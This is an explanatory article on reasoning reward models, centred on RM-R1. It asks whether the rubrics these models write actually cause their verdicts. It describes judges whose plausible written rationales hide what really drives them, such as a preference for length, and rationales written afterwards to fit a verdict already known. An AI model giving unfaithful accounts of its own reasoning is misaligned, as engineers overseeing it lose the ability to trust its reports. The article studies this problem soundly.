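# Reasoning reward models that write rubrics: how RM-R1 works, and whether its stated reasons drive its verdicts

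## Reward models, written reasons and what faithful means

A reward model is a machine-learning model that judges a language model's outputs, so that training can push the language model towards better ones. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, and paying people to grade every answer a chatbot produces during training would cost far too much. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgments, fit a reward model to them, and use it to grade answers in place of people. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

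Reward models predate today's chatbots. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment supplies the reward. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) instead learned a reward from a human overseer's comparisons of short stretches of an agent's behaviour. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied the same approach to the language model GPT-3 in three steps: fine-tune the model on examples, train a reward model on human preferences, then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. Human labellers preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. Reward models are now also used for data filtering and best-of-N sampling, in which a system draws several answers to one prompt and keeps the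 one with the highest score (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, *RewardBench 2*, 2025).

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which an annotator has marked as better. Papers call the better response "chosen" and the other "rejected". For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five annotators rated each pair on a six-step scale, from one response being much better to the other being much better, and justified their choice in a sentence or two. The team kept the three annotations that agreed most closely, and discarded the pair if even those three lay far apart. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the ceiling on accuracy for some older, less carefully built preference sets at 60 to 70 per cent, because the annotators disagreed so often.

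### From choices to scores

A scalar reward model takes a prompt and one response and returns a single number, with no text. To build one, developers usually take a language model, remove the layers that turn its internal state into a next word, and put a single linear layer in their place. The difficulty is that annotators supply choices and the model has to supply numbers. The usual bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that an item's chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths combined. If the strength of response *y* to prompt *x* is written as *e* to the power of a score *r(x, y)*, the probability that *y*₁ beats *y*₂ is

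$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Suppose the model gives one response a 3 and the other a 2. The gap is 1, so the formula gives 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹), or about 0.73, which is the predicted probability that a human chooses the first response. A gap of 0 gives 0.5 and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. Scores of 103 and 102 would also give 0.73, because only the difference enters the formula, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out.

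Training uses the formula in reverse, to find scores that fit the recorded preferences. For each pair, the developers compute a loss, log(1 + *e*^(*r*rejected − *r*chosen)), and adjust the model's parameters to reduce the average. A pair with a gap of 1 has a loss of 0.31 if the chosen response scores higher and 1.31 if the rejected one does. The loss depends only on the gap, so a score of 4.5 has no fixed meaning by itself. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that it doesn't need one, because a reward model only has to put responses in the right order.

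A scalar reward model sometimes scores a wrong answer above a correct one, and the score is of little help in finding out why. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave one such model three answers about Schrödinger's cat. A correct answer, which named quantum superposition, scored 4.48. An answer that was identical except that it wrongly said "entanglement" instead of "superposition" scored 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the short wrong answer has about a 50 per cent chance of beating the correct one, and the longer wrong answer has about a 54 per cent chance. Liu and colleagues attribute the longer answer's higher score to its length, and they are probably right, but they had to infer this from a comparison they set up themselves because the score doesn't show what produced it.

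### Judgments in words

A generative reward model gives its judgment as text. It typically reads the prompt and both responses together, writes an assessment, and ends with a verdict that a program extracts. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, trained a family of these models, which they call reasoning reward models, to reason at length before giving a verdict. For a conversational prompt, RM-R1 writes a rubric (a list of evaluation criteria with weights), assesses both responses against it, and then chooses A or B. An LLM judge is similar, but it is a general language model that has been prompted to evaluate responses rather than specially trained to do so. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, regard LLM judges as a form of generative reward model and expect the two fields to merge. Some hybrid models combine the generative and scalar approaches by writing a critique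 and then producing a number.

Written judgments were appealing largely because they might be more accurate, since reasoning before answering had helped language models with mathematics and code. They were also appealing because people could inspect them. Chen and colleagues describe scalar models as opaque and present RM-R1's reasoning as interpretable. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey of reward models that use rubrics, calls the older approach a "black box" and traces the alternative to education research. Teachers who grade an essay on overall impression are prone to the halo effect, in which one good quality influences their judgment of all the others. Grading criterion by criterion was meant to reduce this effect and give pupils more precise feedback. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a 2025 survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues, similarly claims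 that explicit criteria make a model's reward "easier to audit".

People found this attractive because, if the judge of the Schrödinger answers had written a rubric with 40 per cent of the weight on thoroughness, a developer could have read it, seen that the weighting was the problem and changed the instructions. The same survey warns that a rubric may leave out an important requirement, so that the reward misleads even when the feedback reads fluently. A careful reader might notice the omission. A worse possibility is that the rubric is excellent but had no influence on the verdict.

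### Four properties of a judgment

Four separate things can be right about a written judgment.

- The verdict is correct: the response it favours really is the better one.
- The reasons are sound: they are true, and they match the reasons that experts would give.
- The verdict follows from the reasons: a reader with the rubric and the evaluation in hand, and the last line covered up, would arrive at the same choice.
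- The reasons caused the verdict: the model chose A because of the considerations in its text, and would have chosen differently if those considerations had come out differently.

Only the causal property is faithfulness in the strict sense. The standard definition comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which distinguishes faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output, from plausibility, how convincing people find the explanation. A rationale (everything the judge writes in support of its verdict, including the rubric) will usually be plausible if its reasons are sound and the verdict follows from them, but it can be plausible even when neither is true.

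The literature on reward models often doesn't distinguish between these. In the RM-Bench paper, a "faithful reward model" is one that gives the correct response the higher score, so "faithful" means that its verdicts are correct. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* raises concerns about models that reach the right judgment through a rubric that is "incomplete, redundant, or otherwise unfaithful", but an incomplete rubric may still accurately record how the model decided. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, want rewards to encourage the "faithfulness of intermediate steps" but don't define the word there.

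In a hypothetical case, a judge has been trained on pairs in which the better response was nearly always the longer one. A user asks when the Berlin Wall fell. Response A gives 1989 and adds two accurate sentences about the opening of the border that November. Response B gives only the year 1991. The judge writes a rubric that gives factual accuracy 70 per cent of the weight and useful context 30 per cent. It then writes that A has the right year, that 1991 is when the Soviet Union dissolved, and that only A offers any context, and it chooses A.

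A historian would agree with every line of this rationale. The verdict is correct, the reasons are sound, and anyone who applied the rubric would choose A. But suppose the judge had already settled on A because it was the longer response, and the sentences about dates had no influence on the verdict. The rationale would then be unfaithful, and nobody could tell by reading it. If B had been longer, the judge would have chosen B and written a rationale to support that choice, perhaps with a rubric that put most of its weight on depth of explanation.

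The difference matters in practice when someone trains a chatbot against this judge. The chatbot's answers grow longer because the judge rewards length, while the logged rationales discuss factual accuracy. An engineer who searches those rationales for the source of the padding will not find it. A scalar model with the same bias would do the same damage to the chatbot, but it would produce no rationales to mislead the engineer. Jacovi and Goldberg make a similar point about a court that relies on a program's prediction of reoffending. They say that an explanation that convinces the human judge without reflecting the program's reasoning may be the worst case.

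A stated reason can be faithful and still lack the other virtues. If a judge wrote "A is longer, so A wins", and length did cause the verdict, the reason would be bad but faithful. That sentence would be more useful than the historian-approved rubric for finding out what drives a reward.

### Why reading the reasons does not settle it

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that expert agreement cannot test faithfulness. People cannot tell by looking whether an explanation matches a model's inner process, because if they understood the process they would not need the explanation. Comparison with reference answers doesn't test faithfulness either, because it measures what the model *should* have considered rather than what it did consider. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes the same distinction by quoting a definition from the researcher Camburu, which says that a correct argument for solving the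 task exists independently of how any particular model reached its decision.

Usefulness is no better as a test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights contain no information about how the system works.

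A reasoning reward model writes its rationale before its verdict, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In Chen and colleagues' formal definition, each token depends on all the tokens before it, so the verdict can depend on the rubric. This order doesn't guarantee that it does, because each token also depends on the prompt and the two responses. Information about length, or about which response came first, can therefore affect the verdict directly, without passing through the written reasons.

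There is reason to doubt that a reward model's written reasons are faithful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that RLHF may work against faithful self-explanation. It also reports that most evaluations of such explanations look only at plausibility, and that the field has no agreed measure of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as something researchers cannot observe directly and must approach through proxies, each with its own assumptions. The better proxies all use intervention. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) concludes from earlier work that subjective assessment is inadequate, and that researchers have to change something and see what happens to the answer.

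Such tests should be expected to show degrees of faithfulness rather than give a yes or no, because an explanation compresses the process it describes and will always deviate from it on some input. Jacovi and Goldberg think searching for single counterexamples has become unproductive. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which tasks and on which inputs. That seems the right question for a reward model too, since a judge might follow its rubric when one response contains a plain factual error but judge by length when the two are close in quality.

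### What the benchmarks measure

Five datasets come up again and again in research on these models, and four of them score only whether the verdict is correct.

RewardBench, by Lambert and colleagues, contains 2,985 pairs of responses across ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. It measures how often a model ranks the better response higher, and guessing would score 50 per cent. Wang and colleagues note that the top models now exceed 95 per cent, and that in some of the mathematics pairs the correct answer is in a box while the wrong one follows a heading, so a model could choose correctly from formatting alone. In its successor, RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, the model must pick the one correct response out of four, which lowers the guessing score to 25 per cent. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

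RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can detect subtle errors without being swayed by style. The same language model writes the correct and the incorrect response, and each comes in a concise version, a detailed one, and a detailed one with formatting. The hardest comparisons pair a plainer correct response with a more elaborate incorrect one. On these, leading scalar models in 2024 scored 46.6 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

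*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models on more than 18,000 pairs from 49 real-world scenarios. It also includes a best-of-N test, in which the model must rank the winner above every loser on a list. GPT-4 supplied the labels. Human annotators agreed with them on 75 per cent of a sample of helpfulness pairs and 78 per cent of harmlessness pairs, so an RMB score partly measures agreement with GPT-4.

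JudgeBench measures whether an LLM judge can tell correct from incorrect responses to hard problems in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Each of its 350 pairs has one objectively correct and one objectively incorrect response. Tan and colleagues give the judge every pair twice, swapping the order of the responses, and count contradictory verdicts as errors, so a judge that always chose the first response would score zero.

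HelpSteer3-Preference is both a training set and a test, with 40,476 samples covering general, scientific, coding and multilingual tasks. It is the only one of the five in which human annotators wrote down why they preferred one response, so it is the only one that can be used to compare a model's reasons with theirs.

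## How RM-R1 gets from two responses to a verdict

RM-R1 is a family of six models in three sizes, from 7 to 32 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues made three of them from Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, and three from models that DeepSeek had already trained to reason at length. All six take a question and two responses, labelled Chatbot A and Chatbot B, and choose one response using a procedure that Chen and colleagues call chain-of-rubrics. The procedure is mostly a page of instructions that the model reads before the question, and training makes the model better at following them.

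### Two branches

The model first writes a label for the task, either "reasoning" or "chat". Chen and colleagues define reasoning tasks as those that involve mathematics or coding, or that need domain knowledge or several steps of inference. Chat covers open-ended or factual conversation, rewriting in a different style, safety questions and general requests for help. These definitions overlap, since a medical question is factual conversation and also needs domain knowledge. The label the model chooses determines which set of instructions it then follows.

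If the label is "chat", the model writes a rubric for the question, gives each criterion a weight, and justifies the criteria and weights within the rubric. Then it writes an evaluation comparing the two responses, with separate tags for quotations and paraphrases of each chatbot, and ends with A or B in a fixed format.

RM-R1 writes the rubric before the evaluation, but it has both responses in its input from the start, so it could still write criteria that suit one of them. A teacher who fixes the marking scheme before reading the essays can't favour one in this way.

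If the label is "reasoning", the model solves the problem itself instead of writing a rubric and weights. It then judges the two responses on correctness, completeness and quality of reasoning, using its own solution as the standard. In their conference slides, Chen and colleagues say that the solution replaces the rubric. They argue that correctness matters most for such tasks, and that general criteria may help less than working out the answer.

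The judge's own solution, which it uses as the standard, may be wrong. Suppose a user asks for the chance of rolling at least one six with two dice. Response A gives the correct answer, 11/36, and response B gives 1/3. If the judge makes the common mistake of adding 1/6 and 1/6, it will also get 1/3 and mark the correct response as wrong. But a reader can find the mistake in the judge's solution. A reader can also see when the verdict contradicts the solution, as it would if the judge got 11/36 and still chose B. Judgments in the chat branch can rarely be checked this clearly.

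To measure what the instructions add, Chen and colleagues trained versions of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with different prompts and tested them on RewardBench. They used only reinforcement learning for these versions, whereas the finished RM-R1 was also trained on worked examples from stronger models. With a prompt that asked only for a comparison and a verdict, average accuracy was 89.5 per cent. Asking for a rubric on every task raised it to 90.1, and adding the sorting step raised it to 90.8. Sorting helped mainly on reasoning tasks, where accuracy rose from 94.2 to 96.3 per cent. On the ordinary chat pairs, accuracy fell from 93.0 to 92.3 per cent, a difference of two or three pairs out of 358.

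So the instruction to write a rubric added about 0.6 of a percentage point. This small gain doesn't show how many verdicts the rubric influenced. The rubric could have produced it by changing many verdicts, with slightly more made right than made wrong, or by changing hardly any.

The three variants that started from DeepSeek's models get a much simpler prompt. Those models take no system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message), so the instructions go into the user's message. The abridged version that Chen and colleagues print contains instructions to judge impartially and give a verdict in the fixed format, but none to label the task, write a rubric or assign weights. Yet the largest of these variants has the highest average in the family across RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, 81.5 per cent against 81.2 for the Qwen-Instruct model of the same size. The two started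 from different models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the rubric, but the result does suggest that long reasoning can support accurate verdicts without an explicit request for criteria and weights.

### The sickle-cell example

Chen and colleagues print one chat judgment in full, from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen version. The user typed "symptoms of sickle-cell disease". Chatbot A gives a bare list of eleven symptoms. Chatbot B briefly describes the disease, lists seven symptoms with a sentence or two about each, and advises seeing a healthcare provider.

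RM-R1 labels the task as chat and writes a rubric with four criteria: accuracy of information (40 per cent), comprehensiveness (30 per cent), clarity and organisation (20 per cent) and helpfulness (10 per cent). Its stated reason for giving accuracy the most weight is that correct information about medical conditions is crucial. It then copies out both lists and assesses them on each criterion in order. On accuracy, it describes some of A's items, such as "painful red or yellow skin lesions" and "vision loss", as "not typical of sickle-cell disease". On comprehensiveness, it describes A's list as longer but B's seven symptoms as more representative. It also rates B higher on clarity and helpfulness. Its verdict is B, which Chen and colleagues mark as correct.

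The remark about vision loss is doubtful. Mayo Clinic lists vision problems among the symptoms of sickle cell anaemia, the form of the disease it describes, and blindness among the complications. According to *Complications of SCD* (2024), a page from the US public health agency CDC, sickled cells can block blood vessels in the eye, sometimes without any symptoms until patients suddenly and permanently lose their sight. *Retinal Challenges in Sickle Cell Patients* (Motulsky and El Bachti, 2026) reports that the disease affects the eyes of roughly 30 to 50 per cent of adult patients.

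The judge treated vision loss as evidence that A was inaccurate, but A had only listed it as a symptom, which it can be. Someone describing a typical patient could still reasonably leave it out. Motulsky and El Bachti note that the retinal damage often progresses without symptoms, so many people who have it still see normally. *Sickle Cell Disease*, a page from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, doesn't list vision loss among the early symptoms.

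The rest of the accuracy comparison is also weak. The judge's objection to A's skin lesions has more support, since neither Mayo Clinic nor NHLBI lists them as a symptom. But all ten of A's other items appear, at least in part, on one of those two pages. One of B's items, dark pigmentation of the skin, especially on the hands and feet, also appears on neither page. *Sickle Cell Disease in Children and Adolescents*, a medical review, describes case reports of pigmented nails and palm creases in patients who take the drug hydroxyurea, which would make them a side effect of treatment. The judge didn't mention this problem with B's list. It also didn't mention that B leaves out jaundice and swelling of the hands and feet, which A includes and which are two of the three early symptoms on NHLBI's list.

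B's description of the pain is a strong point in its favour. Mayo Clinic calls episodes of extreme pain a major symptom of the disease, and A's list mentions pain only in connection with the skin lesions. The judge copied out B's entry on pain but never referred to it in its assessment. A doctor might well choose B too, and might give that entry as the main reason.

The label may also have mattered. If the model had labeled the question as reasoning, it would have written its own list of symptoms first and compared both responses with it. That comparison might have shown that B left out jaundice. But the list might also have left out vision loss, in which case the model would have made the same mistake with more confidence.

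### The claim that RM-R1 follows its rubric faithfully

Chen and colleagues present this case as evidence that RM-R1 writes good rubrics and "faithfully follows them". They repeat the claim in their conclusion and attribute it to qualitative analyses. They seem to mean that the evaluation addresses each rubric criterion and that the verdict agrees with the evaluation. This is a weaker claim than faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, which concerns what caused the verdict.

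The printed case shows that the model can write criteria that suit the question and work through all of them. It also shows why written reasons are useful, since anyone with a medical reference can find the error about vision loss. A scalar model that scored B above A would have given no reasons to check.

This case can't show how often the model does this, because Chen and colleagues selected it. It also can't show that the weights influenced the verdict, because the judge preferred B on all four criteria and B would have won under any set of weights. The verdict may have had causes that are missing from the rationale. B is several times longer than A, so a judge that preferred longer responses would also have chosen it.

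The comparison Chen and colleagues print alongside it doesn't help. They gave the same question to a version of the model trained only by reinforcement learning. This version chose A, using a rubric that put 40 per cent on relevance, 30 per cent on comprehensiveness and 30 per cent on clarity, with nothing on accuracy. They criticise this rubric as superficial, which seems fair for a medical question. Yet this version also assessed the responses on its own criteria and chose the one it had praised more. If that is what following a rubric faithfully means, the judgment they reject counts as faithful too.

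They infer that the better rubric led to the better verdict. They may be right, but the two versions were trained differently, and each might have favoured its response from the start and written criteria to match. Giving each version the other's rubric would be more informative, because a verdict that depends on the rubric should then tend to change. Editing the accuracy paragraph to favour A and letting the model continue from there would also be more informative.

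### Nothing adds up the weights

If the two responses were closer in quality, the weights would decide the verdict. In an invented example, a judge uses the sickle-cell rubric to score both responses out of ten, and finds B more accurate and slightly more helpful, and A more comprehensive and slightly clearer.

| Criterion | Weight | A's score | B's score | A's weighted score | B's weighted score |
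|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 6 | 9 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Comprehensiveness | 30% | 9 | 6 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Clarity | 20% | 8 | 7 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Helpfulness | 10% | 7 | 8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Total | 100% | | | 7.4 | 7.6 |

B wins by 7.6 to 7.4. If the judge had given accuracy and comprehensiveness 35 per cent each, with the same scores, A would have won by 7.55 to 7.45. With clarity and helpfulness fixed at 20 and 10 per cent, B's lead is

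$$3\,(w_{\text{accuracy}} - w_{\text{comprehensiveness}}) - 0.1$$

so B wins only if accuracy outweighs comprehensiveness by more than about 3.3 percentage points. Few people could say whether accuracy deserves 35 or 40 per cent of the weight in an answer about symptoms, yet here the winner depends on it.

Real judges do split in this way. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked LLM judges to compare pairs of responses overall and on separate attributes. For one pair about home workouts, all 19 judges in the analysis found response B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer on insight found response A more insightful. They still split 8 to 11 over which response was better, perhaps because they weighted the same qualities differently.

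RM-R1 has no code that does the sum in the table. In some other systems, such as those in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026), a formula multiplies each criterion's result by its weight and adds up the products, so the weights are bound to count. In RM-R1 the weights are words in a text, and the verdict is one more token that the model generates after them. Chen and colleagues write the probability of a whole judgment *j*, made up of the tokens *j*₁ to *j*ᴛ, as

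$$r_\theta(j \mid x, y_a, y_b) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} r_\theta(j_t \mid x, y_a, y_b, j_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the question, *y*ₐ and *y*ᵦ are the two responses, and *j*₍<ₜ₎ is everything the model has written so far. The formula has no separate term for the weights, which are part of *j* along with the rest of the rationale. The two responses can still influence the final letter directly.

RM-R1 can therefore print a verdict that contradicts its own totals. Say it wrote out the whole table, with totals of 7.4 for A and 7.6 for B, and then gave A a 20 per cent chance of being the next letter. If the letter were drawn at random with those probabilities, about one run in five would end with A, and the program that reads the verdict would record A as the winner.

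There is usually no weighted sum to check RM-R1's verdict against, because Chen and colleagues ask the model for weights but not for scores on each criterion. The sickle-cell judgment, for example, contains no scores. To calculate a sum, a reader would have to turn phrases such as "less helpful due to inaccuracies" into numbers, and two readers could easily choose different numbers and get different winners.

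Outright contradictions between the evaluation and the verdict are probably still uncommon, because language models tend to continue a text coherently. After four paragraphs in favour of B, the most likely letter is B. A mismatch is more of a concern in mixed cases like the one in the table, where the evaluation praises each response for something and either letter would read naturally. The stated weights should decide these cases, but these are also the cases where the verdict can most easily depart from them.

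Experiments with other judges give some reason to take this seriously, although they all used prompted general models rather than RM-R1. Cao and colleagues estimated how much weight four judges gave each attribute from their overall choices, then gave them a rubric naming six important attributes. The rubric made the small model Qwen3.5-4B more accurate, but moved its estimated weights further from the ones it was meant to encourage. For all four judges, the original attribute judgments predicted overall choices less well once the judge had the rubric. Cao and colleagues conclude that a rubric gives no direct control over the weights. However, their rubrics let the judge decide how important each criterion was, and a model that writes down percentages might follow them more closely.

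*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a blunter test, which kept 1,000 medical conversations and their responses fixed and reversed the meaning of the criterion. A judge that applied the criterion should have reversed its verdict every time, but the model Gemma did so in only 16.8 per cent of the pairs and LLaMA in 32.2 per cent. A fairly small language model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been poor reversals even after a manual check, but that is unlikely to explain failure rates of 83 and 68 per cent.

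*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports how much of the variation in a judge's overall verdicts its own scores on the separate criteria can explain under the best-fitting weighting. The share ranges from 74 per cent for GPT-4o-mini down to 10 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-32B, apparently the model Chen and colleagues used to make their largest DeepSeek variant. The paper attributes the rest to factors outside the rubric. Some of it could equally be random inconsistency, which would be less worrying than a hidden preference, but a reader could not recover the verdict from the scores in either case.

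## How RM-R1 is trained, and what its training does not reward

RM-R1's training has two stages. First, an ordinary chat model imitates about 8,700 judgments written by stronger models. Then reinforcement learning trains it on about 64,000 preference pairs, with a reward that depends only on the verdict. The three variants built on DeepSeek's models skip the first stage, because DeepSeek had already trained them on 800,000 examples of long reasoning.

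### Imitating stronger models

Distillation means training one model to reproduce the outputs of a stronger one. Chen and colleagues set aside about 12 per cent of their pairs for it and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge each one. About a quarter of Claude's judgments were wrong, mostly on the harder chat pairs. For each wrong judgment, the team gave OpenAI's o3 the prompt, Claude's judgment and the correct verdict, and o3 wrote a replacement that reached it. The team used Claude first because it did well on easier tasks and took safety into account, whereas o3 was better on hard tasks but tended to favour helpfulness over safety.

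The body of the paper gives a simpler account, in which the stronger model explains why the labelled response is better. If so, all 8,700 rationales were written to justify an answer the model had already been given. The appendix's version is more detailed and more likely to be correct, since a model given the answers would be unlikely to get a quarter of them wrong.

The chat model then learns from these judgments one token at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to the token that Claude or o3 actually wrote, and training reduces the loss

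$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log r_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the prompt with both responses, and *y*ₜ is the token at position *t*. A token the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one it gave 0.1 adds 2.30. All tokens count equally, so a percentage in the rubric matters as much as the verdict letter at the end. This is the only stage of RM-R1's training that compares a rubric's wording with a better example. It is short, with a single pass over the data in batches of 128, or about 68 updates.

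### Reasons written to fit a known answer

About 2,200 of the 8,700 judgments came from o3, which was given the correct verdict before it wrote the rubric. Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a tablecloth. Response A gives one clear method, response B gives five with caveats, and the label favours A. Claude chooses B for its thoroughness. o3 is then told that A is correct and has to write a rubric under which A wins, perhaps with 40 per cent of the weight on ease of use. If the label had favoured B, o3 could have put that 40 per cent on thoroughness instead. o3 isn't told why the annotators preferred A, and if they chose A by mistake, it will still write a rubric that justifies the choice.

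A model that imitates such judgments may learn to choose criteria that suit a winner it has already picked. New pairs come without labels, so it would have to pick the winner some other way, such as by length or first impressions. This risk is smaller in mathematics, where knowing the right answer can help a writer find the real error. The judgments that Claude got right may also rest on unsound reasons.

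Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, studied what happens when a model writes reasoning towards an answer it can already see. They took questions from a public chatbot arena, paired them with finished answers, and had a language model write the reasoning in between. One of their measures compares the model's uncertainty about each next token with and without the answer in view:

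$$\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t=1}^{|R|}\Big[H(\cdot \mid q, R_{<t}) - H(\cdot \mid q, a, R_{<t})\Big]$$

In this formula, *q* is the question, *a* is the known answer, *R* is the written reasoning, and *H* is the entropy, which is higher when the next token is harder to predict. If seeing the answer makes each token of the reasoning much easier to predict, the answer is influencing the reasoning.

Peng and colleagues found that telling the model not to reveal the answer made this worse. Slightly fewer of the answer's words appeared in the reasoning, but the steering score rose from 47.5 to 52.5, and to 52.7 with a sterner instruction. They compare this to the psychology experiment in which people told not to think of a white bear keep thinking of one. So telling o3 to write as if it didn't know the verdict would probably not have removed the problem. Having the model first draft an abstract plan,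 made of steps such as "retrieve" and "infer" with no results filled in, did help, lowering the score to 33.3.

They then trained other models on the reasoning. In the most alarming result, Qwen3-8B's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition fell from 70.0 to 33.3 after it trained on ordinary reasoning written with the answer visible. Much of that drop may have had causes other than the visible answers. Peng and colleagues themselves attribute it partly to the training questions, which contained little mathematics at that level, and even their best method left the model at 44.2.

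A comparison on 16,000 questions is fairer because it includes reasoning written without seeing the answer. On ArenaHard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, this reasoning led to a score of 45.2, compared with 44.0 for reasoning written with the answer visible. With a different teacher model, the scores were 37.8 and 35.4. Seeing the answer therefore lowered the scores by 1.2 and 2.4 points. Reasoning that followed an abstract plan led to higher scores, 48.2 and 39.6, even though it was also written with the answer visible.

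Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also provide evidence from a reward model, DeepSeek-GRM, in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. Its training begins with a similar imitation stage but uses judgments written by language models, some of which had the correct answer in the prompt. They noticed that the judgments written with the answer sometimes cut the critique short, especially on reasoning tasks. Yet leaving these out lowered the average benchmark score after the imitation stage from 68.8 to 68.0. Leaving out the judgments written without the answer lowered it more, to 67.4.

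So the loss of accuracy is probably small, and o3's corrections may well have made RM-R1 more accurate overall. Neither study shows whether a judge trained this way picks criteria to fit the response it already favours, because both measured how well the trained models performed, and a judge that rationalises can still be right. RM-R1's case also differs from the one Peng and colleagues tested, in which the known answers were whole responses. o3 was told only which response won. That gave it less text to copy, but it could still decide which response every paragraph should favour.

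### Reinforcement learning on the verdict

The second stage uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each preference pair, RM-R1 writes seven judgments, with enough randomness that they differ. A program reads the letter at the end of each and gives a reward of +1 if it matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. GRPO then compares each reward with the others in its group:

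$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_7)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_7)}$$

The result is the judgment's advantage. Training makes a judgment's tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The change is larger the further the advantage is from zero.

Suppose five of the seven verdicts are right and two are wrong. The mean reward is (5 − 2)/7, or about 0.43, and the standard deviation is about 0.90. Each right judgment gets (1 − 0.43)/0.90, or about +0.63, and each wrong one gets (−1 − 0.43)/0.90, or about −1.58. Other splits give other values:

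| Right verdicts out of seven | Advantage of each right judgment | Advantage of each wrong judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.45 | −0.41 |
| 3 | +1.15 | −0.87 |
| 5 | +0.63 | −1.58 |
| 6 | +0.41 | −2.45 |
| 7 | 0 | none to score |

When all seven verdicts are right, or all seven are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the advantages are zero. The model then learns nothing from that pair, even if some of the rationales are excellent and others are nonsense.

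This calculation does not use the rationale. Among five right judgments, one might have a careful rubric and another might include the doubtful claim about vision loss from the sickle-cell example, and both would get +0.63. GRPO applies that number to every token in the judgment, so the doubtful claim becomes more likely along with the correct letter. The largest positive advantage in the table goes to a lone right judgment on a pair that the model usually gets wrong. GRPO reinforces the reasons in that judgment just as strongly if it was a lucky guess as if it contains a real insight.

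A judge choosing between two responses picks the right one about half the time even if its reasons are worthless. In a mathematics problem with a numerical answer, by contrast, a faulty derivation rarely produces the right number.

Rewarding verdicts can still improve the reasons indirectly. If judgments with careful rubrics are right 80 per cent of the time and those with careless rubrics 60 per cent, the careful ones get higher advantages on average, and the model will write more of them. But this works only if the rubric influences the verdict. If the model picks a winner from the two responses without using the rubric, judgments with careful and careless rubrics will be right equally often, and the reward will not make either kind more common. Training on verdicts alone therefore does the least to improve reasons that have no effect on the verdict. Researchers have since measured rationales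 getting worse under this kind of training.

Chen and colleagues also tried a reward for correct formatting. It made no significant difference, and they dropped it, reasoning that distillation had already taught the format. The second stage's reward therefore does not require a rubric. The prompt still includes an instruction to write one, and GRPO includes a small penalty for drifting from the distilled model.

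### The training pairs

Chen and colleagues took their pairs from three collections. Most came from Skywork Reward Preference 80K, a public set that combines several sources.

| Source | Pairs | Domain |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie Pro, Llama 3.1 version (Skywork) | 29,682 | Reasoning |
| OffsetBias (Skywork) | 8,504 | Chat, aimed at length bias |
| HelpSteer2 (Skywork) | 7,221 | Chat |
| WildGuard (Skywork) | 6,709 | Safety |
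| Magpie Pro (Skywork) | 2,030 | Chat |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 8,000 | Reasoning |
| Math-DPO-10K | 10,000 | Reasoning |
| Total | 72,146 | |

By these labels, 66 per cent of the pairs are reasoning tasks, which RM-R1 is meant to judge without a rubric. Only the chat and safety pairs, about 24,500 in total, would normally need one. The labels for which response is better are easier to trust in some domains, such as code, than in ordinary chat. A model made the code pairs by deliberately putting bugs into working code, so the worse response is known to be worse.

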